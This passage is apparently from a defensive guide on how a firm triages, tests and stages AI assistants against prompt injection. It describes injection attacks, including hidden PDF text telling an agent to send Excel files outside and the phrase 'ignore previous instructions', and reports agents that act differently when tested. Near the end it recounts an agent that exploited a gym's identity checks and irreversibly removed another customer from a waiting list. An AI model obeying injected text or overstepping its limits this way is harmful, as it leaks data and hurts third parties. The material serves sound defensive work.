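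3. **What can it read and do?** The worst outcome depends on which data the tool can reach and whether it can send that data anywhere. A tool that reads public web pages and only writes summaries can wait. One with access to the mailbox and an outgoing channel goes to the front of the queue.
4. **Is there exploitation, or only a demonstration?** Look for a named victim, an entry on an exploited list or a vendor's statement that it has seen attacks. Demonstrations still count, but they usually allow days instead of hours.
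5. **Is there a fix?** Check whether the vendor has already applied it or the firm has to install it. Whether to delay an update is a separate decision about timing.
6. **What can we switch off meanwhile?** If there is no fix, or the fix will take days to reach every computer, the firm needs a compensating control, a measure that limits harm while the vulnerability remains.

The firm can normally close a report only on the answer to the first question. The other answers determine how fast it acts and what it does. If it starts with severity or exploitation, it could spend an hour researching a product it does not own.

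### What severity scores can and cannot tell the firm

Many advisories include a score from 0 to 10 from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. In version 4.0, the analyst answers 11 questions to reach the base score. Five concern how hard the attack is, such as whether it works over a network and whether the victim has to do anything. The other six concern harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and of any systems connected to it. The base score does not estimate how likely an attack is or take into account an organisation's own systems, such as the example firm's 30 mailboxes.

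That last gap matters more for AI tools, because the harm depends so much on their permissions. The security website Hive Security gives a score of 9.3 for EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which one unopened email made Microsoft's Copilot send out company files. But *SkillVetBench* (2026), which examined add-on packages called skills that extend what an agent can do, found a mean CVSS score of only 3.57 for malicious skills containing prompt injection and 1.84 for those that exposed data. Stressing CVSS's shortcomings helps the study promote its own method, in which a language model judges the skills. Still, a firm that ignored everything below 4.0 would have ignored a typical malicious skill of either kind.

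CVSS also has no direct way to describe some failures of AI systems. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a study of risk assessment for systems built on language models, used the older version 3.1. That version could not directly represent an attack that runs up the victim's bill for model use, or one that traps an agent in a loop of tool calls. The researchers had to choose the closest available options, and different kinds of attack ended up with similar scores. Using another general method can also change the rating. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated attacks with both CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's general risk rating, and one attack was rated medium under CVSS but low under OWASP.

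OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to close the gap. The analyst starts with the CVSS base score and rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1, including its autonomy, its tools, its memory between sessions and whether it takes instructions in ordinary language. The ten ratings add up to a factor sum. Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, gives the formula for version 0.8:

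Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift raises the score part of the way from its CVSS value towards 10, and raises it further for a more capable agent. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers have used the flaw, 0.97 if there is a working demonstration and 0.50 if there is neither. The mitigation factor is 1.00 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong protection. In Westcott's example, a flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0, a factor sum of 7, a working demonstration and partial protection. The uplift is 4 × 0.7 × 0.97, or about 2.7. Adding this to the CVSS score gives 8.7, and multiplying by 0.83 gives a final score of 7.2.

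In the same example, the AIVSS score would rise only from 7.2 to 7.3 if criminals began using the flaw, although the firm would want to act much faster. The formula is therefore little help in answering the fourth triage question.

*Beyond the Mandate* tested whether different people reach the same AIVSS result. One person first scored the threats to the payment protocol. Eight others from universities and industry then each rated 15 threats from a selection of 25. Their answers led to the same severity band as the original score in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). Agreement was good, but nobody checked whether higher-scoring threats cause more harm. The questionnaire also told the raters which system design to assume, whereas a firm would have to work that out for itself.

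The test used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the multipliers. One threat in the study, in which a shop's text misleads the buyer's agent, had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5. Version 0.5 gave it a score of 7.2, or high. With the same inputs, the version 0.8 formula gives 9.4, or critical. The agreement measured in the test may not hold for the current version, and a firm should not compare scores from different versions.

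Westcott doubts that most firms can use AIVSS yet. Scoring a flaw with it takes detailed knowledge of the system and of AI security, and the guide calls for a new assessment whenever the system's risk profile may have changed. His company, Spektion, counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's Codex programming tool between January and mid-July 2026. If only 3% of those changed the risk, a firm would have to rescore a single flaw about 17 times in just over six months. Spektion sells software that monitors what programs do while they run, so it gains if firms stop trusting scores, but anyone can check the release counts. The example firm can use a published CVSS score to order reports that are otherwise alike, but it should not close a report because the score is low.

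### How soon attackers act

VulnCheck's median of 80 days from publication to first exploitation covers only flaws that attackers exploited. A firm also needs to know what share of disclosed flaws attackers exploit. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides an independent estimate. It studies Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Before the project, attackers exploited 1.4% of the disclosed flaws in those companies' products within a month. After it began, the companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, and the share exploited fell by about two thirds.

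Mosk compared the companies with other large non-Chinese firms and found no change in the number of exploited flaws. Defenders therefore had more reports to read but did not face a matching rise in attacks.

Attackers exploit only a minority of flaws, but they can do so very quickly. Some are zero-days, which attackers are already using when the public first hears of them. Mosk cites research by Jibunoh and colleagues showing that such a flaw stays unpatched for a median of nine days after somebody detects the attack, and a mean of 34 days because a few take much longer. During that time there is no update to install, but a firm with a tested off switch can turn the tool off. Mosk's results come from large software companies and do not separate AI products from the rest. He could see when vendors released fixes but not when customers installed them.

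Vendors often fix a flaw in a hosted assistant before it becomes public, as with ShadowLeak, so the time since publication can be misleading. Unlike a flaw in one product, a method such as prompt injection can also be reused against other products. Miggo's calendar attack on Gemini became public early in 2026, after Google had fixed it. By July, criminals were advertising a tool that generates calendar invitations with hidden instructions. There is no evidence that the seller copied Miggo, and an advertisement does not prove an attack. But Google's fix protected Gemini from one version of the attack, and attackers could still use the idea against other assistants.

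### Criminal use of indirect prompt injection

The largest independent measurement found many prompt injections on the web but very few attempts to steal data. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for almost 4,000 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines and checked the matches by hand, reviewing similar ones in groups. Of 15,387 confirmed injections, only 13 were attempts to extract data, and nine of those sought only the system's hidden instructions. Website owners had placed most of the injections on their own pages, often to disrupt or detect automated visitors. The most common injection was an instruction to the model to return random numbers.

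The team then tested injections on 13 models that were summarising web pages. The models complied in at most 8% of trials, and in about 1% or less when the page kept its original structure. But July's MemGhost attack, which researchers designed for particular agents, succeeded in most runs, so a model that resists crude injections may still be vulnerable to a careful attacker. The search would also have missed injections with unusual wording, and it covered the public web, whereas the example firm is exposed mainly through email.

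Google, which sells AI assistants, searched the same archive and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It found few attempts at data theft and little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases, so the increase could be from a very small base.

Security companies have different evidence from other sources, and they have products to sell. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes tools on criminal forums that put hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. One sample PDF looked like an ordinary confidentiality agreement but contained an instruction to send all Excel files to an outside address. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would obey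 the instruction, given its position in the file. It also said it had not seen criminals use hidden instructions in emails regularly or on a large scale. It cited one confirmed case, from Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, in which a scam page contained hidden text meant to get the page past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) likewise puts the number of confirmed victims at no more than a handful. Both companies sell email protection and would benefit from a bigger threat, so these admissions are more believable than their forecasts. Vendors and independent researchers agree that criminals are experimenting and that confirmed theft is rare. Nobody has good figures for private mailboxes, where a successful attack might leave no trace visible to the victim.

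### Two reports at the example firm

Suppose two reports arrive on the same Tuesday. The first, from The Hacker News, describes a critical flaw, CVE-2026-22708, in Cursor, an AI programming tool that 40 of the firm's staff use. According to the report, an attacker can use hidden instructions to run code on the programmer's computer. The second is Proofpoint's article about hidden text in emails and PDFs. This example uses invented staff numbers and times, and assumes that Cursor's maker has released a fixed version.

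| Question | Flaw in Cursor (alert at 09:10) | Hidden text in emails and PDFs (article read at 14:00) |
|---|---|---|
| Do we run it? | 09:20: yes, 31 of 40 computers have an affected version | 14:10: the article names no assistant, but ours reads emails and PDFs |
| Can outsiders put text in front of it? | 09:30: yes, it reads public code and web pages | 14:15: yes, anyone can send an email |
| What can it read and do? | 09:35: source code; it runs commands with the programmer's access | 14:25: 30 mailboxes and shared files; it sends messages to any address |
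| Exploitation or demonstration? | 09:45: demonstration; not on CISA's exploited list | 14:40: tools on sale; no regular use seen |
| Is there a fix? | 09:50: yes, a new version | 14:50: no |
| What can we switch off? | 10:00: Cursor's ability to run commands | 15:30: sending to outside addresses; creating calendar events |
| Outcome | Update: 29 computers by 17:00, the last two on Thursday | Compensating control, checked at 16:00; review in 30 days |

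The firm stops Cursor from running any commands on each computer until that computer has the new version. Making programmers approve each command would not have stopped the attack, which changes settings in the background so that a harmless command the user has approved runs the attacker's code. Two programmers are on leave with their laptops, so the report stays open until Thursday, when both laptops have the update.

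The hidden-text report cannot end that way, because prompt injection has no complete fix. Instead, the firm traces the steps of the attack. An email arrives, the model follows the hidden text, and the assistant collects the files and sends them out. The firm can block the last step with a mail system rule that stops the assistant from sending anything to an outside address. A rule in the assistant's own instructions would be weaker, since an attacker's text might override it.

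Blocking one route is not enough, because data can leave by others. In Miggo's attack, Gemini copied a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company set-ups, without sending a message. The firm therefore also makes its calendar connector read-only and confirms that the assistant cannot send data to a website, the route that ShadowLeak used. At 16:00, an administrator emails a trial user a message with hidden text asking for a blank spreadsheet to be sent to an outside account that the firm owns, and the rule blocks it.

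Filtering incoming mail could reduce the number of attacks that reach the assistant. In Darktrace's *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* (2026), the company's email product flagged a hidden injection that contained no malware or malicious link. Darktrace designed both the attack and the product, so the test shows that such detection is possible but doesn't measure how often it works. If the firm adds a filter, it still keeps the block on outgoing messages.

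Hidden text could still distort a summary or make the assistant send a misleading message to a colleague. The tool's owner accepts this risk in writing. The log lists the report as "controlled", with a review in 30 days or as soon as the assistant gains a connector or a new permission.

A less careful firm could have closed the hidden-text report at 14:10 because it has no CVE number, severity score or named product, and many ticketing systems require at least one of these. The vendor might also reply that it already filters hidden text, and somebody might record that as a fix. ServiceNow's customers faced a similar risk when the company described an attack on its agents as intended behaviour. Temporary controls also need an owner. Otherwise, after a few weeks of complaints, an administrator may let the assistant write to outside addresses again without knowing why a colleague blocked it.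 The inventory entry should therefore state the reason for the block and who can lift it.

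## Testing a tool before it is admitted

An admission test is the set of checks a firm makes before it gives a tool real data. The example firm stopped its assistant from writing to outside addresses only after reading an article about hidden text, but an admission test could have revealed the danger before the firm connected the first mailbox. To run the test, a firm writes down the task and the worst plausible outcome, maps where untrusted text enters, asks the vendor for evidence, tests an isolated copy with false data, and then decides whether to admit the tool. The first two steps determine what to ask the vendor and what to test.

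### The task and the worst outcome

The task description should be narrow enough to show which permissions the tool does not need. "Help staff with email" would justify almost any permission, whereas "Summarise incoming mail, find files on request and send reminders to colleagues" shows that the assistant has no reason to write to anyone outside the firm. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies also suggest asking whether the firm could simplify or drop the process instead of automating it.

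David C recommended working out the worst outcome by assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. At the example firm, the attacker could read the mail and shared files of 30 staff and send messages in their names. They could copy a client's contract, or write to a customer from the finance manager's real address with new bank details. The firm should record who would suffer and whether it could undo the damage, as it could with a false calendar entry but not with a leaked contract.

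In the agencies' example of such a "confused deputy", an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent has permission to do all of this.

### Where untrusted text enters

The firm then lists each connector, who can put text into it and what that text could lead to. The table covers the assistant's five connectors, with the permissions the firm first gave it.

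| Connector | Who can put text there | What an attacker could make the assistant do |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone with an email account | Send mail or files to any address |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation | Copy private details into an event that outsiders can read |
| File store | Staff, and clients with access to shared folders | Mislead every user who asks about the altered file |
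| Chat | Staff and invited guests | Pass a false request to a colleague |
| Customer records | Customers, through a form on the website | Reveal other customers' details |

An attack can enter through one connector and leave through another. A customer might type an instruction into the web form, and when an employee opens the record weeks later, the assistant might carry it out by email. The firm should test combinations of connectors as well as each one separately.

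### What to ask the vendor

The agencies wrote their advice on designing and developing agents mainly for the companies that build them, but suggest that buyers use it when choosing a product. The questions below draw on that advice and on the problems with disclosure and triage described earlier.

| Ask for | A useful answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rates, the share of attempts that achieve their goal | Separate rates for each setting and number of attempts, with safeguards on and off | One percentage for the whole product |
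| How the testers chose their attacks | People outside the company adapted attacks to this product | The product blocks a list of known phrases |
| Disclosure policy | The vendor accepts reports of prompt injection and tells customers about fixes on its own servers | A general contact address |
| Logs | A record of every item read, tool used and recipient, which the firm can export | A transcript of the conversation only |
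| Model changes | Notice before each change, and the name of any other model that may answer | The vendor may change the model at any time |
| Limits on actions | An administrator can switch off each action in software outside the model | The model has instructions not to do it |

The question about other models matters because one product may use several. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Anthropic's Fable model blocks a high-risk cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. An email assistant would seldom trigger that switch, but a vendor may switch models for other reasons, such as saving money at busy times.

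David C advised buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. A small connector company may have no attack figures. The firm can still use that company's connector if it could tolerate the worst outcome with no protection from the model.

### Known attacks and new ones

Attack success rates depend heavily on whether testers reuse old attacks or devise new ones for the product. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the difference in tests it published in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of tests from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a chat system and a bank. In each test, the agent encountered an indirect injection while doing a legitimate job.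 The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the best models at resisting such attacks.

The strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of the office tests. CAISI then worked with specialists from the UK AI Security Institute on red teaming, testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. They developed new attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back, which let the team rule out that the attacks worked only on the examples it had practised on. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had not designed them for those.

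CAISI also tested five malicious goals, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each goal and 80% with 25. Success varied widely by goal. Attempts to make the agent download and run a malicious program often succeeded, while the file theft succeeded much less often but would have done great harm. A buyer should therefore ask for the success rate for the outcome it fears most.

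The model in those tests is now two years old, so the 81% is weak evidence about products on sale today. But new attacks have also outperformed known ones in later work. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study from October 2025, reported that stronger adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the defence being tested, got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later public competition that tried this on a large scale. The security company Gray Swan ran it, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. Participants attacked 13 models through a web page and saw each response immediately, so they could improve an attack that had failed. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputation would not affect which ones people attacked. They also turned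 off extended reasoning in most models that had it, so the results may differ from those of the same models in finished products.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts and beat every model at least once. The models differed sharply in how often they failed, and more capable ones were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but attacks that worked on the less resistant models were less likely to work on the others. A firm whose assistant uses a less resistant model therefore cannot rely on the assistant being little known, because criminals could reuse attacks written for better-known products.

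### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

A criminal who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *k* attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk. Anthropic measured that rate against an attacker who adapted and combined known techniques.

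Attempts are independent if each has the same chance of success and the result of one does not affect the others. Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose an attack always works in one office set-up out of 100 and never in the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, but repeating it 100 times against one randomly chosen firm still gives only a 1% chance of success.

Measured results usually fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded against that model in 4.7% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have been about 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some combinations of attack and task evidently kept failing however often the testers tried them.

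Other departures from independence raise the firm's risk. An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance with each attempt, unless the firm notices the failures and blocks the sender. The formula therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk. It is most useful for showing why a single-attempt rate is not enough to judge that risk.

The formula also applies to the number of mailboxes. With a success rate of 0.2% and one independent attempt on each mailbox, an attacker would have about a 6% chance of getting into at least one of 30 mailboxes and an 86% chance with 1,000. If the attacker sends everyone the same email, the results will be far from independent, because an email that works once may work in many mailboxes.

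### Injection figures for recent models

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report how it was tested and the results. The table gives prompt injection results from system cards and from Gray Swan's independent tracker, launched in late 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 5 and its rivals come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's card. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6. The tracker results come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

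| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% over 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Control of a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% over 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Control of a computer screen, with safeguards | – | 57.1% over 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test in Anthropic's card | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
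| Claude Opus 5 | Same test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Same test | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Same test | – | 20.0% within 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Gray Swan's tracker | – | 2.3% within 15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Gray Swan's tracker | – | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan's tracker | – | 94.3% within 15 |

The best current models resist injection much better than those of a year ago, and resistance varies widely between models. It also depends on the setting, so readers should check the setting before the figures. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in the coding test but often failed when it controlled a screen. For the example firm, a test with email and file tools is more relevant than either of these.

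A test in which no attack succeeds also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Criminals do not choose attacks at random, so the real uncertainty is greater.

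Figures from different tests cannot be compared directly. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% against indirect injection, a failure rate of 2.87%. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, but it came from a different test, so the two figures do not establish a sevenfold improvement. Cross also gives a score of 99.99% for direct injection. A vendor might be tempted to quote only that score, but an assistant that reads strangers' emails faces indirect injection.

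The newest card may also report worse results further down. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. But it also reports that, when tested without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A firm worried about dishonest employees as well as outside attackers would need to look at both results.

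The tracker is useful because most published figures come from the developers themselves. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls their findings. It also works with the companies whose models it tests, and it developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, though an Nvidia model still had the worst injection result.

Finally, these are mostly tests of models, but the firm is buying a product with its own connectors and settings. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection, Gray Swan has started a three-week bounty for attacks on finished agents. Until such results are available for its own assistant, the firm has to run some tests itself.

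### Testing an isolated copy

The firm asks the vendor for a separate workspace with the same model, settings and safeguards as the real one, and for written permission to attack it. Staff fill the workspace with invented mailboxes, files and customers. Each false file contains a unique phrase, so that anyone checking outgoing messages can see which file leaked. The false data should look like ordinary work, because the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during a test. Anthropic found that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model.

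The testers first give the assistant ordinary work. AgentDojo measures both usefulness and resistance to attack, because an agent that refused every task would be safe but useless. The testers then place hidden instructions in each of the five connectors and count how often the assistant follows them. They vary the wording and the permissions, and they repeat every test because the same model can respond differently to the same text.

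The formula for repeated attempts also gives the number of tests the firm needs. If the type of attack being tested succeeds 5% of the time, 59 independent tests have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the firm needs 299 tests for the same chance. A script can run that many in a day or two, but five attempts by hand would miss a 1% weakness about 95% of the time.

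Suppose the firm runs 60 tests on each of five connectors, and the assistant obeys the hidden instruction in six of the 300 tests. The overall rate is 2%. But if five of those six involved PDFs attached to emails, the rate for the mailbox is at least 8%, and the firm can address the mailbox first.

In the most informative test, a tester signs in as an ordinary user and, without using an injection, asks the assistant to send a harmless file to an outside account that the firm owns. If the mail system blocks the message, it will also block one that an attacker requests by the same route. The tester repeats this for each forbidden action and confirms in the logs that the assistant tried to carry it out, because if the model refuses, the block has not been tested. The team also checks that the logs show who asked for what and that the off switch works within the time listed in the inventory.

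No set of tests can certify that an agent is safe. The agencies warn that the results of current evaluations can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". In January 2026, CAISI (2026) was still asking the public for ways to measure the security of agents. Tests are still good at finding excessive permissions, missing logs and blocks that do not work, and they can show that one setting is safer than another. The firm should treat a successful attack as strong evidence of a problem and a run of failed attacks as weak evidence of safety.

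### When a pass goes out of date

A pass applies only to the model, connectors and permissions tested, on the date of the test. PromptArmor's count of connector changes shows how quickly that set-up can change, and a vendor can replace a hosted model overnight. Attacks change too. Gray Swan ran its competition six times between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026, and each round gave participants another chance to find methods that earlier tests did not include.

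Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported in July that the company's latest models scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal much more. OpenAI therefore trained another model to search for new attacks. TechFeed reported that Anthropic had dropped an older injection test for the same reason. The replacement test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, but developers can learn to make their models resist those too.

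The firm should record the model version, settings, test date and results in the tool's inventory entry, along with the changes that would invalidate the pass. Those changes should always include a new connector or a new permission to send. Retesting after a model change is part of managing updates.

### Admit, restrict or refuse

The person who would answer for the worst outcome should decide whether to admit the tool, with advice from the security team. This is usually the head of the department whose data is at stake. A low attack success rate can support admission but should not decide it alone. The firm also has to consider whether it could tolerate one successful attack. The table applies this to four possible uses of the assistant.

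| Use | If an attack succeeds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise public web pages, with no access to the firm's data | A misleading summary | Admit |
| Summarise mail, find files and send reminders to colleagues | A misleading message inside the firm, or a leak if a block fails | Admit with no outside messages and a read-only calendar |
| Answer customers' emails | A false promise or another customer's details in a reply | Admit for drafts only; an employee checks and sends each one |
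| Change suppliers' bank details on the strength of an email | Payments to a criminal | Refuse |

The second use is the hardest to judge. The agencies recommend agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information, and few business mailboxes would meet that standard. A firm that goes ahead accepts more risk than the agencies advise, and the person who decides should record this in writing. The firm can reduce the risk by leaving out the personnel, legal and payroll mailboxes and by correcting the permissions on files that are open to the whole company. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the firm can then run a small pilot with real users.

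The firm should not let the assistant change suppliers' bank details, even if its test results improve. One successful attack could cost more than the assistant saves in years, and no affordable number of tests could show that the success rate is zero. Having an employee approve each change would help only if she checked it with the supplier by phone, and the assistant would then save little time. The firm can instead use an ordinary form and confirm each change by calling a number already on file. It should record why it refused, so that a department asking again next year has to explain what has changed.

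## Widening access and autonomy in stages

The example firm has approved its assistant for summarising mail, finding files and sending reminders to colleagues. The assistant can't send messages outside the firm, and it can read the calendar but not change it. The firm still has to decide how many of its 1,000 staff get the assistant first, and how soon the assistant may act without asking anyone. In a staged rollout, a firm extends a tool to more users, data or actions in steps, and decides before each step whether to take it. Government agencies recommend staged rollouts for AI agents but leave the size and length of the steps to the firm.

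### The Five Eyes guidance

CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. Six agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance wrote it: the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

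The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups and illustrate each with invented cases. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, as when a calendar bot can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requester's. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets the agent up. In one scenario, a customer support agent checks its permissions once, at start-up, and keeps using the stored result. An attacker who takes over a scheduling add-on can then use account functions that should require a fresh check each time.

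Behaviour risks cover actions that the owner did not intend, with or without an attacker. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks come from the links between agents and tools. A small fault might make several agents pass a vague task back and forth until the system runs short of resources, while other agents accept a false result. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision, such as approving a payment, and their scattered logs do not show which one made a mistake.

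A pilot lasting a few weeks can reveal odd behaviour and gaps in the logs, because these tend to appear during ordinary work. It may miss excessive permissions, which may cause no visible trouble for months. An administrator can find those faster by reading the settings on the first day.

The agencies' main advice is to keep agents to low-risk tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. The example firm exceeds those limits by connecting mailboxes, so it has more reason to follow the agencies' advice on "progressive deployment". That part of the guidance recommends increasing access and autonomy in phases, keeping human oversight as the agent becomes more independent, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to pull back. It doesn't specify how many users to start with, how long to wait or what failure rate to accept.

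The UK's NCSC published its own summary the same month. It advised organisations to start with "tightly bounded pilots" and clearly defined tasks, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Before deployment, organisations should know who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

### The NCSC's interim advice

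On 20 August 2026, the NCSC added interim advice for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* linked the advice to a government-backed assessment in July, in which researchers found 19 cases across ten test runs in which agents took actions involving real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to attack an open-source software project through its supply chain. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm.

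The NCSC advises first working out how much autonomy the task needs. In *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, Turner describes the guidance's three forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the actions. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have worked.

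The organisation should write down what the agent may do and which "red lines" it must not cross. During a long task, the software may compress earlier text to make room for more, and an important instruction can be lost. The NCSC therefore recommends repeating critical instructions and also enforcing the limits with technical controls outside the model.

Some of the advice suits organisations that build their own agents better than those that rent one. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction. The lowest allows unrestricted access, while the highest allows no outside connection and requires the model to run on the organisation's own machines. The example firm cannot reach the highest level because its vendor hosts the model. It can still give the assistant an identity separate from any employee's, use credentials that expire quickly, and limit the hours in which the assistant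 acts.

The NCSC is writing formal guidance with partners to replace the interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The new guidance had not appeared by early October 2026. A firm writing its own policy should check for it, because the agency expects good practice to change as evidence accumulates.

### Four ways to widen a rollout

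Adding users gives attackers more mailboxes to reach and increases the number of people who might misunderstand the tool. It also widens the range of work the tool handles, since a recruiter and an accountant receive different emails from different strangers.

Giving an AI tool access to more data can add more risk than giving more people access to the tool. For example, connecting the finance department's shared folder for 50 people may create more risk than adding 200 people whose files contain little confidential information.

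Letting an assistant take more actions means that mistakes and attacks can cause new kinds of harm. If an assistant that summarises emails can also edit customer records, a mistake or an attack can lead to a wrong delivery as well as a misleading summary.

**More independence** means the assistant no longer needs a person's approval for an action it could already take. This adds no new permission, so a firm that reviews only permissions may not notice the change. In Claude for Chrome, for example, a user could make this change by switching on "Act without asking".

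The firm should normally widen access or autonomy one change at a time. Suppose it adds 200 users and stops requiring approval for reminders in the same week, and complaints then double. The new users may be confused by reminders that had been wrong all along, or the people approving reminders may have been catching errors. If the firm had made only one change, it would have a much better idea of the cause.

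A supplier may also give the assistant new abilities that nobody at the firm approved, for example by adding write access to a connector that could only read. The firm should switch off any such ability until it has decided whether to allow it, as it would for a change of its own.

### Which actions the firm can undo

In August 2026, an Australian case showed how an agent can do lasting harm without an attacker. CybersecAsia, citing an ABC News report, wrote that Andrew, who works for a company that develops AI products, asked his agent to book a popular early-morning gym class. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw with a Claude model, found a weakness in the booking system's identity checks and used it to reserve places further ahead than the gym allowed.

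Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent removed another customer from the list. It said this was part of testing what it could do, and later admitted that it could not restore the customer's place, according to AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber security response team.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. Andrew had asked what was possible, but the agent took action. The Directorate advised people to have a human approve agents' actions, particularly when other companies' services or other users are involved.

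Andrew could have cancelled his own booking, but he could not put a stranger back in a queue. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on who can reverse it, and a firm should be especially careful with actions that affect people outside its control. An approval step would have helped only if the software had flagged the removal as needing approval. A list of permitted actions, with everything else blocked, is safer than a list of forbidden actions, which might not have covered the weakness the agent exploited in the booking system.

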